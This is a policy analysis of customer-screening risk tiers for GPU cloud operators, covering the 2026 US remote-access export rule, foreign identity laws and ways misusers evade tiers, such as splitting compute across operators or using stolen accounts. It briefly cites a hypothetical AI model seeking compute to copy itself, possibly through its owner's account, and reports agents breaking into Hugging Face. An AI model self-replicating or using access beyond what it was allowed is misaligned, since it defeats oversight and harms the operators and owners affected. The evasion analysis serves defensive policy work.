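A fraudster would struggle to pass as a customer who needs a thousand GPUs, because the provider would want to see financial accounts, investors or a large deposit. A well-funded laboratory with dangerous plans would have less trouble. The provider's staff already talk to all customers of this size, so they could ask for a written purpose with little extra work. The contract would also need to let the provider act if the answer turned out to be false.

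## What does the law require of operators?

Since 19 November 2026, operators outside the United States have needed a US licence before renting large numbers of advanced American chips to companies from China and certain other countries. No contract with a customer can remove this duty. An earlier US proposal would have made American operators verify the identity of their foreign customers, and India and China have imposed their own identity rules.

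### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced AI chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not mention renting, so Chinese companies appeared free to rent the chips they could not buy, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported them in large numbers (National Law Review, 2026).

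The US response was *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the equipment is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in a restricted country. TPP, or total processing performance, is the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in a restricted country also count. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

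The licence requirement covers operators as well as chip sellers. US export law treats some changes within a foreign country as a "transfer", and the bureau counts a change of use as one. Suppose a Norwegian operator lawfully imports 2,000 chips for local customers and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator needs a licence, even though the chips stay in the same building with the same owner. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the operator would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original import. The bureau decides each application case by case.

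Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not apply to computing rented from an American site. So the same Chinese company could rent the same 1,000 chips in Virginia without a licence under this section.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

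989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

If the chip uses 8-bit numbers instead, it runs twice as fast and the result is the same. The bureau therefore avoids one problem with estimating FLOP from a bill, which is that the answer depends on a number format the operator can't see.

Dividing 12 million TPP by the H100's 15,832 gives just under 758 chips, or 750 if the H100's TPP is rounded to 16,000. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer chips.

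| Chip | TPP of each chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Renting 223 B300s from Nebius at $9.50 an hour each would cost about $1.5 million a month. A customer spending that much would be large for a small operator but modest for a big cloud. The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have received without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing. The Trump administration never enforced that plan, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

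The threshold depends on how much computing a customer can use at once, not on how long they use it. A Chinese company could use 700 H100s for two years and stay below it. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Few developers would spend two years on one training run, but they might train several smaller models in that time. An operator would apparently need a licence to provide such a company with 800 H100s for a weekend.

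An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between connected sites. If it provides 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm, each site has about 6.3 million TPP, but the bureau adds the two together if the data centres are "linked". Data centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule doesn't clearly settle whether an operator must add up the computing it provides to separate restricted companies. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the threshold. If each company counts separately, an operator can ignore any customer that size. If their computing is added together, 95 unrelated Chinese customers with one server each would take the operator over the threshold, and it would have to know the home country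 of everyone who rents a server.

A customer can still divide its demand between operators. Five operators with no network links between them could each rent a Chinese company 700 H100s, and none would exceed the threshold or know about the other rentals. The company would struggle to train one large model on chips scattered like this, but it could run finished models or many small experiments on them.

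### Customers who act for somebody else

An operator can't satisfy the rule just by checking where its own customers are based. Computing also counts as "for" a restricted company if the operator's customer trains models for that company, helps train them, or provides models to it.

Suppose an Australian software firm rents 800 H100s in Japan to train a customer-service model for a Chinese airline. The operator may need a licence, even though the firm and its owners are Australian. To find out, the operator has to ask the firm who its customers are, but the firm may have promised them confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to amend their contracts, and that some of their customers will too.

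The words "providing models" could apply broadly. A company might rent thousands of chips abroad and run a managed model service on them, with a few Chinese firms among its customers. Requests from all its customers share the same GPUs, so nobody can say how many TPP the Chinese firms have "access" to. If they send 1% of the requests, counting the whole service would be harsh and counting 1% of it more sensible, but the company would then have to measure each customer's share, which will change every hour.

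### What counts as knowing

The rule applies only to people with "knowledge", but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that US export law defines this to include awareness that something is highly probable. A seller must also obtain enough information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller can go ahead only after resolving the doubt.

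This gives the rule much of its force over foreign operators, who might otherwise worry little about an American agency. An operator in Norway that wants next year's chips has to satisfy the company selling them, even if it doubts that the US has jurisdiction over it.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) turns this into practical advice for operators. They should:

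- screen customers and their beneficial owners for links to restricted countries;
- get customers to state what they will use the machines for, including any training of models;
- ban restricted use and resale in their contracts, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate;
- add up the computing allotted to each group of related companies across linked sites;
- refer any large customer with such links to senior staff before accepting it.

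Most of this resembles Egan and Heim's scheme, though with a much lower threshold and a narrower purpose. The contract terms may be the most useful part against ordinary misuse. CoreWeave's 2025 agreement with OpenAI gives CoreWeave no right to suspend the service for misuse. An operator that now has to insist on audit and suspension rights for export reasons could ask at the same time for slightly wider ones that cover fraud or hacking.

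Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. This would create a risk tier with its own machines for legal reasons. Like any separate pool, it would leave some GPUs idle. It would make the operator's records easier to defend but would not change what the customers in it could do.

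### Sorting by country and volume

The rule sorts customers by where their parent company is based and how much computing they use, not by whether their use is harmful. If a Chinese hospital group rents 800 H100s in Japan to train a model that reads scans, its operator needs a licence. The scammer with eight H100s is at 1% of the threshold, so the rule would not cover them wherever they lived. It probably would not cover a criminal gang from a restricted country that used a single server either, unless the operator had many other customers from such countries and had to count them together.

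The bureau's rules are meant to prevent foreign governments, rather than scammers, from misusing advanced models. It is concerned about weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, which could need a lot of computing. For that purpose, the volume of computing is a reasonable guide to capability, and nationality is a rough guide to which government could demand the results. Officials review each application, so they can also consider what the customer plans to do. The hospital group might get its licence, but it would wait longer than a Japanese competitor that needs none.

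The one exclusion based on use is for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator may provide unlimited computing for these without a licence if the supplier reports the arrangement. The customer must use the machines only for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and a system that generates anything new does not qualify. A Chinese shopping company could rent thousands of chips to recommend shoes, but would lose the exclusion if it also used them to generate product descriptions.

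Operators would have trouble checking whether a customer's training falls under the exclusion for recommenders. Developers train recommenders on the same chips as language models, and the programs that recognise training from telemetry were not built to distinguish the two. The exclusion may also be temporary. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exclusion.

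US policy on buying and renting is also hard to reconcile. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling some chips to China, including that the buyer use rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. An operator in Norway, by contrast, now needs permission to rent Tencent 758 chips. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and NVIDIA says it has since stopped its H200 shipments to China.

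### Five countries and a deadline

A second part of the rule applies by destination, regardless of the customer. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden users. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are based in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies approved in advance, but the rule's summary names only the other five countries.

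The exemption gives American clouds an advantage in those countries. Microsoft can supply its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But once the chips are installed, Microsoft has to follow section 744.24. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that section has no exception for data centres that American companies run.

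Some evidence supports the bureau's suspicion of the region, though it consists partly of allegations. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which names organisations that sellers generally cannot supply without a licence. The bureau has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

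Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A pending application is not enough. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume" here, though WilmerHale thinks the bureau means the same 12 million TPP.

If the bureau takes more than 90 days to decide on an application, a cautious operator will have to abruptly cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but operators must comply in the meantime.

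### Does the bureau have this power?

For years the bureau gave the opposite advice. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned that a company providing computing over a network doesn't ship the customer any goods, software or technology, so there is no export to control.

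The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over access through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it needed a new law. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law by 18 November, and the bureau then issued the rule anyway.

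The bureau can argue that the rule still controls goods. Section 744.24 requires a licence to send or transfer a chip, and governments have long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive equipment after they receive it. The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. The argument is good for new shipments, where a seller is sending something abroad. It is weaker for the Norwegian operator whose chips never move, because only the buyer of the service has changed.

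The bureau also says that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China has always covered cases in which a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. This test has no minimum size, so it could cover a site with 100 GPUs if a Chinese company used 60 of them. The bureau wants companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster understandably calls such claims "contestable", since an operator that followed the bureau's published opinions could now have to choose between reporting a violation and waiting to see whether anyone accuses it of one.

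Congress could settle the matter for future rentals. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. But Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill. These include a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban Chinese access to the most advanced chips, whether by purchase or remotely. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions, but Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 1 December.

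### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

Earlier, in January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule closer to ordinary know-your-customer checks. The draft would require US companies that rent out raw compute, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who own them. They would also have to record details such as names, addresses, means of payment, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

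The draft had no minimum size, so it would have covered a foreign customer with one small server. It came partly from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise their attacks. It would also have let Commerce restrict or ban accounts from a particular country or person after finding that they were being used for such attacks.

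An operator could ask to be excused from the identity checks if it ran a good enough programme to detect and deter abuse. This was sensible because verifying a customer's name does little to stop a hacker, but looking for signs of hacking might.

Under a separate duty that came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also set the threshold of 10^26 operations, operators would have had to report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. This would have covered only the very largest customers, but operators would have had to report them even if they had done nothing wrong.

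The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, objected to the proposal on privacy grounds. An operator cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would lead operators to collect information about Americans too. This would probably include passports or other documents from people who rent a server to host a blog. Some of those people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists protecting sources or activists whose governments are looking for them. The stored identity documents would also attract thieves.

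A defender of the proposal could answer that most paying customers have already given the operator a name and card number, and that the operator, not the government, would hold the records. This is a reasonable answer for companies but a weak one for the journalist, because the government can demand records from an operator. The checks might also fail against hackers who use stolen identities or front companies. Most of the people who lost privacy would be honest, and the checks would mainly catch careless criminals.

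The 2024 proposal was still a draft in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, which had been the basis for the AI reports. Trump's own 2021 order still provided a legal basis for the identity checks. The November 2026 rule did not bring them into force, because it amends only the export regulations and concerns data centres abroad. The two schemes would have complemented each other fairly well, because the 2024 proposal covered American operators, including the American sites that section 744.24 leaves out.

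### What other governments require

India went further in April 2022, when its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued rules for data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address. They must record each customer's verified name, address and contact details, its ownership, its purpose in hiring the service, the rental dates and the internet addresses it used. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

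The Indian rules apply to customers of any size, so they cover the scammer. Once somebody traced the emails, the operator could give the police a name. The operator must verify a customer's name and address but only has to record the purpose, and it does not have to turn anyone away. Several international VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, responded by removing their servers from India. They could still serve Indian customers from elsewhere, so the rule moved part of the business beyond the regulators' reach. An operator with thousands of GPUs in a building could not leave India as easily as a VPN company, but its customers could switch to an operator abroad.

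China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud is the law that most directly addresses the scam. Companies must obtain a customer's real identity before they provide cloud services or server hosting, and must refuse customers who won't give it. They must recheck suspicious accounts and can limit or suspend them. They must also take reasonable care to detect customers who use hosting and similar services to support fraud.

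That last duty is about what a customer does, which neither the American export rule nor India's record-keeping covers. It may push operators that rent out bare machines to look at more of their customers' work, because these operators see so little fraud. A government that can identify everyone who rents a server can also use the records to find its critics, so the privacy objection to the American draft is much stronger in China.

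The European Union relies more on complaints. Its Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on companies to monitor the information they store for customers. But companies that host information, including cloud companies, must give people a way to report illegal content. A company can lose its protection from liability if a report makes the illegality clear and the company fails to act promptly.

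Suppose a bank in Spain traces the emails sent to pensioners back to a rented server in Ireland and finds a copy of its login page there. If the bank reports the page to the operator, the operator has a strong legal reason to take it down. The operator must tell the police if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, but emptying a pensioner's bank account would not normally qualify. Unless another law requires a report, the operator could remove the page, close the customer's account and leave the bank to call the police.

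## How much misuse would risk tiers fail to reach?

A scammer whom an operator refuses may give up, open another account, go to a different operator or buy a computer. The share of any kind of misuse that risk tiers prevent is therefore roughly

*c* × *b* × (1 − *m*),

where *c* is the share that takes place on the machines of operators with tiers, *b* is the share of that which the tiers block, and *m* is the share of blocked customers who succeed some other way. Suppose half of all AI-written scams run on such machines, the tiers block 60% of those, and 70% of the blocked scammers carry on elsewhere. The tiers then prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9% of the scams.

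Those numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because an operator rarely learns what a customer does after being refused. Small-scale misuse and false identities reduce *b*. Privately owned computers reduce *c*, and careless operators and downloadable models increase *m*.

### The computing that misuse needs

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The hardware needed depends mostly on how much memory the model takes up. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 has 235 billion weights and uses about 22 billion of them at a time, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. At one byte per weight, the model needs 235 GB. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of memory, so three could just hold the model and four would leave some working space.

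Some open models have about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they are too big for the 640 GB of memory in an eight-H100 server, but they fit at half a byte per weight, with some loss of quality. Eight of the newer B300s have about 2,300 GB, enough to hold these models without that compression. The scammer's one server can therefore run most open models, for about $76 an hour at Nebius's price.

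The arithmetic involved is tiny by the standards of customer checks. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Writing a million emails of 1,000 tokens each would take

2 × (22 × 10^9) × 1,000 × 10^6 = 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

Retraining takes about three times as much computing per token. The table compares these jobs with the first threshold that Egan and Heim proposed, which is the computing used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

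| Job | FLOP | Share of the GPT-4 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Write a million emails with Qwen3 | 4.4 × 10^19 | About one 480,000th |
| Retrain Qwen3 on 75 million words, or some 750 long novels | 1.3 × 10^19 | About one 1,600,000th |
| Train the open model Kimi K2.5 from scratch | 5.8 × 10^24 | Just over a quarter |

Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would write the emails in about four hours. Text generation usually runs much slower than that, but even at a tenth of the speed the job would finish within two days. Retraining every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, so a customer might have to rent a few more servers for a short time. The total would still be far below the 758 H100s at which the US export rule begins to apply.

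The last row is a bigger problem for customer checks, because the thresholds are meant to catch training from scratch. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. A developer could have trained a model like Kimi K2.5 on rented machines without reaching a GPT-4-sized threshold. A company based in China could do it on 700 rented H100s in about eight months and stay under the export rule's limit too. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and a laboratory that trains on another model's answers benefits from computing it didn't do itself, but several other leading open models are also estimated at between 4 and 5 × 10^24.

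The government could lower the threshold, as Egan and Heim foresaw, but each reduction would cover more harmless customers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which the cost of training one of the most advanced models rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to at least $18 billion in 2030, while the cost of bringing an open model up to the previous generation's level falls to about $5 million. If something like this happens, a threshold that rises with the largest runs will cover a shrinking share of the developers who can build a capable model.

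Some harmful systems need too little computing to come near any threshold. When the US government was considering in 2023 whether to make cloud companies report their AI customers, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that facial recognition needs far less computing than a large language model, according to Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*. Egan and Heim would leave such misuse to other safeguards, including intelligence work on known groups and cooperation between government and industry against hacking.

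### Would heavy use stand out?

An operator might hope to find misuse by looking for customers who use a model unusually heavily. A weaker model can often match a stronger one if it uses more computing on each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A criminal who relies on an open model might therefore need a lot of computing.

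Goemans and colleagues are unsure, though, whether this kind of misuse involves enough computing for a cloud company to notice, and whether it will continue to.

The costs of recent tests suggest that some misuse may take too little compute to stand out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one such attempt with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs $46 at advertised prices. Ten attempts a day for a month would cost about $14,000. Renting a server with eight B300 GPUs for that month costs about $55,000, so this much activity could go unnoticed in a single ordinary rental.

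Goemans and colleagues think the signals are more useful in combination. If a filter flags possibly dangerous text just as a customer's use jumps, the operator has a reason to read a few selected logs, unless the activity fits the work that a verified customer has described. This is a sensible design for a managed model service, but nobody filters the text on a bare machine, so the operator would see only the jump in use. They suggest that confidential computing might one day allow some checking on such machines, but doubt that operators could do enough of it legally and profitably, and say the approach still needs investigation.

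### One customer under several names

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by splitting their money between days and accounts, and the United States then made the splitting itself a crime. Egan and Heim expect some developers to divide large training runs in the same way.

Finding one customer behind several accounts is easier if one operator hosts them all. Heim and colleagues call this relatively straightforward, because the operator can compare everything the accounts do. Anthropic's experience supports this. It used payment methods and the timing of requests to link thousands of accounts that were copying Claude. But linking has limits, since Anthropic reported a larger campaign a few months later.

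A training run divided between operators is harder to detect. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a customer needs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. If the customer spends 30 days with each of three operators, each operator supplies only a third of the total, but at full speed. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to record the rate of computing as well as the total. If the customer uses all three operators at once, each sees only a third of the speed too. The machines then have to exchange results over long distances, which makes training slower and more difficult.

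Heim and colleagues also argue that developers would struggle to avoid a threshold by splitting a training run between operators. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. With a threshold just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to divide the work between more than ten operators to stay under it, and few operators have enough chips. This is a good argument for a run ten times the size of the threshold, but a run one and a half times the size would need only two operators. The argument also assumes that dangerous models will always need more computing than today's best, which Kimi K2.5 gives some reason to doubt.

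Operators could close much of this gap by sharing information about their customers. Anthropic has already shared technical signs of abuse with other companies, so some sharing is feasible. Sharing how much computing each customer buys is only a proposal, and a more sensitive one, because competitors would be exchanging commercial secrets. Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on what competition law allows. Heim and colleagues suggest a technical system that would reveal a run split across operators without revealing anything else.

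Egan and Heim's scheme, Google's terms and the US export rule all extend duties beyond the direct customer, but information gets lost as it moves through resellers. If each reseller passes on accurate details 80% of the time, accurate details will get through two resellers 64% of the time and three about half the time.

Such duties still let an operator cut off a reseller that refuses to identify its customers, even if the operator never learns who the final user was. The reseller's honest customers would lose access too, so the operator should probably give them a chance to open their own accounts.

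Risk tiers depend on checks that can tell real identities from false ones. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites were already offering convincing AI-generated pictures of fake identity cards. Checking a company's number against a government register is a better defence than looking at a picture, but it does not help if the company is real and its owner lies about what it does.

### Trusted accounts in the wrong hands

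Strict checks at sign-up don't stop someone who steals a trusted account. Operators would naturally respond by watching for sudden changes in how an account is used, such as when a customer who has only summarised documents starts generating images from a new country.

Most of these alerts would be wrong, but they would be easy to check. Suppose an operator has 1,000 trusted customers, a thief takes over one account a month, and an alert catches 90% of thefts while wrongly flagging 2% of the other accounts. It will produce about 20 false alarms for each theft it finds. The operator can check each alert by asking the account's owner, who has every reason to tell the truth about a theft. Alerts should therefore work better against thieves than against dishonest customers, who have no such reason to tell the truth.

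Alerts based only on the amount of use would miss a thief who keeps a stolen account's usage at normal levels, and probably would have missed the group that used stolen keys to Azure's image service. To catch such cases, an operator has to notice a change in the kind of use, but on a bare-metal server it can see little beyond addresses and hours of use. Anthropic's planned warnings to large customers should help, but they were not ready in September 2026. For now, the case for such alerts rests more on reasoning than on evidence that they work.

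The intruder could also be an AI system. Egan and Heim mention a model that tries to get more computing power to copy itself, and suggest that operators make sure every account belongs to a real legal entity. That might stop a system from opening an account, but not from using its owner's account.

### Other operators and private machines

Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, malicious customers and risky projects will move to places with less scrutiny. There is some evidence that customers move. The Israeli unit that lost access to some of Microsoft's services reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon, and several VPN companies took their servers out of India to avoid its record-keeping rules.

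One proposed remedy is a club of countries that sell the most advanced chips only to places with proper checks. The United States and its partners could do this because they control the manufacture of those chips. The November export rule resembles a narrow version of this, since it requires sellers to ask foreign data centres how they screen customers. Heim and colleagues caution that a club could damage the American chip industry and would work only while its members kept their lead. Some governments might also advertise weak rules to attract business, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

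Risk tiers applied by cluster operators would miss people and companies that use their own hardware. Many large AI companies run their own data centres, so they would be responsible for checking themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest protections for whistleblowers and direct inspections by regulators in these cases. At the other end of the scale, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis from August 2025, which found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. A person who owns such a card has no billing record with an operator and no account to suspend. Heim and Egan argue for rented computing partly because an operator can switch off a rented chip at any time, which a seller cannot do after a sale.

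Tiers can still slow criminals down. Suppose a scammer's account lasts 20 days before complaints close it, and opening a new one takes one day. The scammer then works about 95% of the time. If the operator traces complaints and closes the account within five days, and identity checks delay a new one by five days, the scammer works half the time and income falls by nearly half, even if nobody is caught. These figures are illustrative, and the benefit disappears if a less careful operator will open an account in a day.

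### How far open models trail

Reserving a powerful model for approved customers works only until a model of similar ability is free to download. Several groups have measured how long that takes.

| Source | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Four to seven months |
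| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |

AISI's tests had put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in separate tests. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The true gap in general ability may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that researchers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and the gap look wider than it is.

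A gate therefore works for months, until open models catch up. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can repair their systems before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public received a filtered model of similar ability, well within a gap of four to seven months. A restriction lasting years would achieve much less after the first year, unless open models fall further behind. They could, since AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

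Once a model's weights are public, no operator or developer can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open models. Attacks can also cost little. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. That sum would rent eight B300s for about 13 hours. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* describes the model as surprisingly small for its results, so it may need less hardware than its rivals.

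The best time to control an open model is before its release, and only the developer can do that. Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reported that Z.ai was delaying publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish its safety work. Governments have done less about open models at this stage than about closed ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

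Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack could also stop millions of others. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model in a day and most hospitals do not.

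### Which replies have evidence behind them

| Way around the tiers | Best reply | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Using little computing | Restrict models and features as well as GPUs | AWS, Google and Microsoft already do this, but it has no effect on a model the customer brings |
| Several accounts with one operator | Link accounts by payment and behaviour | Anthropic found campaigns this way, though others followed |
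| Several operators | Share information and record the rate of computing | Companies have shared signs of abuse; sharing customers' totals is a proposal |
| Resellers | Pass duties on by contract | Google and the US export rule do so, but both sets of duties date from 2026 |
| Stolen accounts | Ask the owner about sudden changes | Mostly reasoning |
| Open models | Use the months before open models catch up | Measurements by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI |
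| Other operators and private machines | Impose cost and delay; coordinate between countries | Arguments, and a comparison with banking |

Tiers work best on closed models that only a few companies run. Nearly all use of such a model passes through operators that can restrict it, so *c* is close to 1. A customer they turn away has no equal substitute for some months, so *m* is low. The misuse that tiers miss comes mainly through stolen accounts and requests that get past the filters.

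Risk tiers work next best for very large training runs. A developer who needs tens of thousands of connected chips has few providers to choose from and is easy to spot from billing records. Tiers miss companies that train on their own machines, and they will miss more developers if the computing needed to train a capable model keeps falling.

For a scammer using an open model, *m* is probably close to 1, because another operator or a graphics card would work nearly as well. If nine in ten of the scammers whom operators turn away can continue this way, tiers would prevent at most 10% of these scams, even if every operator adopted them and never let a scammer through.
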